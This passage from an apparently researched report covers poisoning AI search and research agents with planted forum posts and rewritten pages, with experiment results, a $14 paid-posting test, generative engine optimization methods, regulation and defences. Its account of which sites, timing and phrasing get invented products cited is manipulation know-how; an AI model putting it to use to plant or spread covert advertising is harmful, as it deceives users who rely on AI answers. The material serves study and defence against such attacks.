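| Product named, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

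Co-STORM adds every snippet it receives to its notes, so it cited the altered page each time a search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, which removed more of the planted text. STORM had the highest overall rate because it searches most widely. It retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with 6 for OmniThink, so it had more chances to find the altered one.

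When a search returned the altered page, STORM always recommended an invented roadside assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency, though each topic had few runs. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency.

The snippet test makes the promoter's task look easier than it is, because the researchers put their words directly into the snippet. On the real web, the search engine chooses the extract, which might not include a new comment at the end of a long thread. In the full-thread test, which avoids this problem, the researchers added about 130 words at the end of each thread, usually the least favourable position. The addition made up less than 4% of the text that the agents retrieved, but the agents still named the product in 18% to 31% of runs.

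The researchers did not test whether moderators would have removed the text, or how long a search engine would have taken to pick it up. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to manipulate.

### Commercial agents and supplements

The researchers asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions and counted the sources cited. Publicly writable sites accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). The researchers did not attack these commercial agents because they could not intercept the agents' searches and considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web.

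Gemini also cited the same pages repeatedly, including a YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited in 19 reports, so it appears more exposed. The evidence about OpenAI's system is harder to interpret, because the system may seldom retrieve Reddit threads, or it may read them and cite something else.

The researchers later tested Co-STORM with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances, most of which US regulators have not approved. The planted snippet was written as if by a user who had been disappointed by the substance in question and switched to an invented one. Searches returned the altered page for 99 questions (21.5%), and the invented compound appeared in 46 reports (10%). Some mentions were mild, such as a remark that some users had switched to it. The rate was lower than for most other topics because the questions were more varied,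 so one page came up less often.

### Tests on the live web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao and DeepSeek. The researchers first recorded which sites each service cited. Google AI and Grok cited Reddit most, while ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most, at 3.2% of its citations.

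They then published 27 articles on nine sites that the services often cited, and included distinctive phrases so they could recognise their own text in the answers. The three topics were a made-up concept, a made-up product, and a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed. The percentages in the table cover only the answers each service gave from the day it first cited one of the articles.

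| Topic | Services that cited an article within a week | Answers citing one | Answers repeating a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Doubao cited the made-up concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. Over the full week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted phrase. In the product test, which is closest to covert advertising, the services linked to the articles much more often than they repeated the claims. But in a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food, 28.8% of answers contained a planted phrase, so the first product may not have been typical.

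An answer is easier to influence when nothing else has been written on the subject. The made-up concept had no competing pages, whereas a search for a real brand of running shoe would return many. Similarly, the training experiments suggested that an obscure company was a more plausible customer than a famous one.

The choice of site also mattered. For five topics about little-known places, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that the services often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site got the first response every time. One of the other sites needed 20 articles to get any response, and a self-hosted blog got none within a week, even after 40. This supports the idea that promoters benefit from the reputation of an established site.

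The nine sites did not include Wikipedia or Reddit, where volunteers are more likely to object. When the researchers tested 22 sites, Reddit was also one of the harder ones for new accounts to use. The results therefore apply most directly to blogs, video sites and Chinese publishing platforms.

The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, but some services were still citing them four days later, probably from stored copies. AI answers may therefore take days to change after a volunteer removes a paid edit. The delay sometimes helps volunteers, because a search engine may never copy an edit that they undo within an hour.

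Developers can also change their sources suddenly. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% by mid-August. The figures come from Promptwatch, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, and it could not rule out a fault in its data collection. If the figures are right, anyone who had planted Reddit comments to influence ChatGPT lost most of the benefit within a week.

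### Does generative engine optimization work?

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is marketers' term for trying to get AI answers to cite or repeat web content. Much of it is open and legal, such as adding clear facts to a company's own website. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term to research in 2024 and reported that rewriting a page, for example by adding quotations, statistics and citations, could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%.

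*C-SEO Bench* (2025) later found that most such methods were largely ineffective. Improving a page's place among the results given to the model, as traditional search optimization tries to do, helped much more. A critical survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), reports that only three of the benchmark's 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain. Unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests, chance alone could account for one or two of those. Gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same method, since an answer has room for only a few sources.

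Automated rewriting works better than hand-written methods. *E-GEO* (2025) tested product descriptions on five AI systems and found that instructions refined by repeated trial beat all fifteen hand-written methods. By the survey's count, ten of the fifteen had no effect or made matters worse. *AgenticGEO* (2026) describes a program that learns which kind of rewriting suits a page. With one model, it scored 25.48 on a measure of visibility, compared with 23.71 for the best earlier method and 20.69 for stuffing the page with keywords.

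However, *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most of these tests start with the page already among the texts the model reads. On the real web, a search engine has to return the page first, and rewriting the page might lower its place in the results. In the Cornell experiment, searches missed the target page in 24% to 43% of runs with snippets, although the researchers had chosen the page that came up most often. Searches would miss a new company website much more often. A comment on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's existing position in the results, which makes covert posting more attractive than optimizing an unknown site.

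### Planted posts on Reddit

Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in 2026. They said companies were using the forum to influence AI search, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The Cornell paper links the ban to publicity about its findings, but 404 Media reported the ban a week before it covered the paper.

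One moderator gave 404 Media an example, reported in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone posted screenshots from a peptide-dosing app and asked for advice about their cholesterol. After the thread had attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderator believed that the app's creators were behind the thread and had used bots to write some of the comments.

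Other forums have had similar trouble. Moderators of a business software forum banned promotional posts in June 2026, and r/jewelry's moderators warned members about disguised marketing after a retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager", according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*. These reports are good evidence that companies plant posts, but moderators don't see how chatbots use those posts. They also can't always tell a planted comment from a real one, since an ordinary customer might well praise a restaurant in 13 words.

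Reddit caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, according to TNW's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, citing a Bloomberg report. Like Trustpilot's figures, this count of removals leaves out spam that got through. Volunteer moderators still handled more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025.

### What the sellers claim and what a test purchase found

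RedRover, which sells GEO services, advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts", according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*. The head of another GEO agency told reporters that the agency had got clients' posts into ChatGPT within a day, though Reddit later removed some of them. The timing is plausible, since Liu and colleagues saw responses almost as fast, but nobody outside the agency has checked the claim.

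Clients also have trouble checking whether these services work. 古 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, describes Chinese sellers who promise a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations, charge from 9.9 yuan (little more than a dollar) to several thousand yuan, and offer screenshots as proof. But the answer to the same question can change with the model, the wording or the user's account, so a seller who asks often enough may get a favorable screenshot without having influenced the chatbot.

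Liu and colleagues tested one seller by paying it $14 to promote a made-up imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the seller had delivered 13 posts on five Chinese sites, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour after delivery, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the made-up details, which no service had mentioned before the purchase. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers knew who had paid, what the seller had posted and what the chatbot then wrote, but it comes from a single purchase on a subject nobody else had written about.

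### Enforcement in China and elsewhere

Regulators have begun to act against such firms, most visibly in China. In October 2026 Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO firm 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) for inventing rankings in bulk, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes the voluntary standards that China adopted after a television exposé of the trade. They cover manipulation and how sellers measure visibility, set prices and write contracts. The standards may help honest buyers compare offers, but covert sellers can ignore them.

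陈 and 朱 (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that existing Chinese law on advertising and unfair competition covers invented rankings and reviews. Publishing a false claim can be enough to break the law, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a chatbot repeated it or that a customer was deceived. This makes enforcement much easier than if the regulator had to trace a post into an answer. A regulator that accused a firm of disrupting the AI service itself would have to prove more, and a single chatbot answer would not be enough.

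陈 and 朱, who work on competition law at Nankai University, find it harder to classify a campaign that repeats selected facts, none of them plainly false. Skilled paid editors work in much the same way. 陈 and 朱 would hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered the deception, and the seller too if the seller invented the data or knew the client had. They think an AI company should be neither liable for everything its model cites nor automatically exempt.

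Outside China, Google's spam policy covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify its existing rules. Google can demote an offending company's own website, but that won't help with a Reddit comment unless Google can connect it to the company. 404 Media reports that a German court has ruled Google can be liable for the content of its AI Overviews, which gives Google a stronger reason to check its sources.

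### Defences while the system is answering

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked all eight such sites, Co-STORM did not search for replacements. It used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. A model graded the reports 4.26 out of 5 on average, down from 4.30. The loss is small, but the researchers think their measures partly miss what forums add, such as first-hand experience. Blocking also wouldn't stop a promoter from buying an article on another site.

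Another approach is to screen the retrieved text for unnatural language, since some earlier attacks planted garbled text. These filters discard passages to which a language model assigns low probability. The researchers tried three such filters on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. The planted text was more fluent than real users' comments, so the filters would have tended to discard the comments and keep the advertising. Reversing the filters would not help much, because even the best one, given one planted and one genuine snippet, would identify the planted one only about two-thirds of the time.

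Checking the finished report failed too. The researchers compared each report that named the invented product with a clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than pairs of clean reports on the same topic usually were. This test was too easy to pass because the clean pairs answered different questions, and pairs answering the same question would have been a fairer standard. Still, one added recommendation changes little in a long report, and in practice a developer would have no clean version to compare it with.

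Two newer defences did better. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) took 247 questions with five web pages each and rewrote one page per question to include a false claim. Without any defence, the attack succeeded about 56% of the time across three models. Three general-purpose safety filters reduced this by at most 3.2 percentage points. These filters mainly look for harmful content or unsupported answers, and the planted claims looked like ordinary information. A small detector trained on such rewritten pages cut the success rate to about 29%, with almost no loss in answer quality.

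In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against pages rewritten to suit AI systems better without changing their facts. The defence first reorders the search results, using a program trained to rank an original page above its optimized version. It then gives the model written advice on using sources, based on earlier successes and failures. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, the defence cut the rewriting methods' average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the models kept 94.12% of their use of harmless evidence.

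The reordering treats any page optimized in these ways as suspect, including one that a hospital has honestly rewritten to make its statistics easier to find. Both defences were also trained on rewritten web pages, which differ a good deal from a one-sentence Reddit comment, so they may miss the kind of text that worked in the Cornell experiment.

A simpler measure is to warn the model. *E-GEO* found that a short instruction to flag questionable content made open manipulation a disadvantage. The instruction's effect on promotion that reads like a plausible customer's remark is less clear.

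Asking for a second source can backfire. *Security of Deep Research Agents* reports that ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious pages when several planted pages supported each other. When 13 posts cost $14, agreement between obscure pages is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, limiting how much any one site contributes to an answer, giving new public posts less weight and looking for clusters of similar posts published close together. The 13 posts they bought would probably have stood out because they all appeared within half an hour, but a seller could spread them over months.

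### When a model's answer becomes a source

A false claim can also last by passing from one source to another. A chatbot repeats a planted claim, someone publishes the answer, an encyclopedia cites that page, and another chatbot then finds the claim in a more reputable source. Anyone checking the claim would find what look like several separate sources, although all of them go back to one advertisement.

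There is some evidence for each step, though it comes from separate studies. Chatbots repeated planted text in both the Cornell simulation and the live tests. Much of the text on the web is now machine-written, but it is unclear how much of it began as chatbot answers. Wikipedia already cites AI-generated news sites, but the evidence doesn't show whether any of those references support a planted claim. Chatbots learn from Wikipedia and cite it, so a planted claim that reaches Wikipedia could return to chatbot answers.

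STORM is designed to write articles in the style of Wikipedia using a language model. In the Cornell simulation, it named the invented product in 37.1% of runs, so a planted comment could go straight from a forum into an article that looks like an encyclopedia entry. Wikipedia's rules prohibit most model-written text in its articles.

Grokipedia, the largely AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, has no such barrier. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of its content was highly derivative of Wikipedia. A paid edit copied from Wikipedia could therefore remain in Grokipedia after volunteers had removed the original. The study did not trace any paid edits, so this is only a possibility.

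Grokipedia also relies on different sources from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cites many more sites that Wikipedia's editors have judged unreliable or blacklisted. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most revised articles, and later 200 on core subjects, with their Grokipedia counterparts. In both sets, a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations went to academic and news sources. Grokipedia also cited fewer sources per thousand words. These findings suggest that promotional pages may enter Grokipedia more easily, but neither study counted such pages.

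Both studies compare the two encyclopedias' content and citations, but neither measures how often chatbots cite Grokipedia. Without that figure, it is unclear whether chatbots pass many of Grokipedia's claims on to users or whether the site mostly reaches its own readers.

How much the circle matters depends on how often a claim gets copied. Suppose that each page containing it leads, on average, to r new pages, through chatbots' answers and the people who publish them. If r is less than 1, one planted page eventually produces a total of

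1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) pages

If r is 0.2, the total is 1.25 pages and the circle hardly matters. If r is 0.9, the total is ten pages, and if r is 1 or more, the claim keeps spreading until people correct it faster than others copy it. The real value of r is unknown and probably varies a lot between claims. Researchers could estimate it by searching the web for distinctive phrases from Liu and colleagues' articles, as Liu and colleagues did. Since those articles have been deleted, any page that still contains the phrases must have got them from somewhere else.
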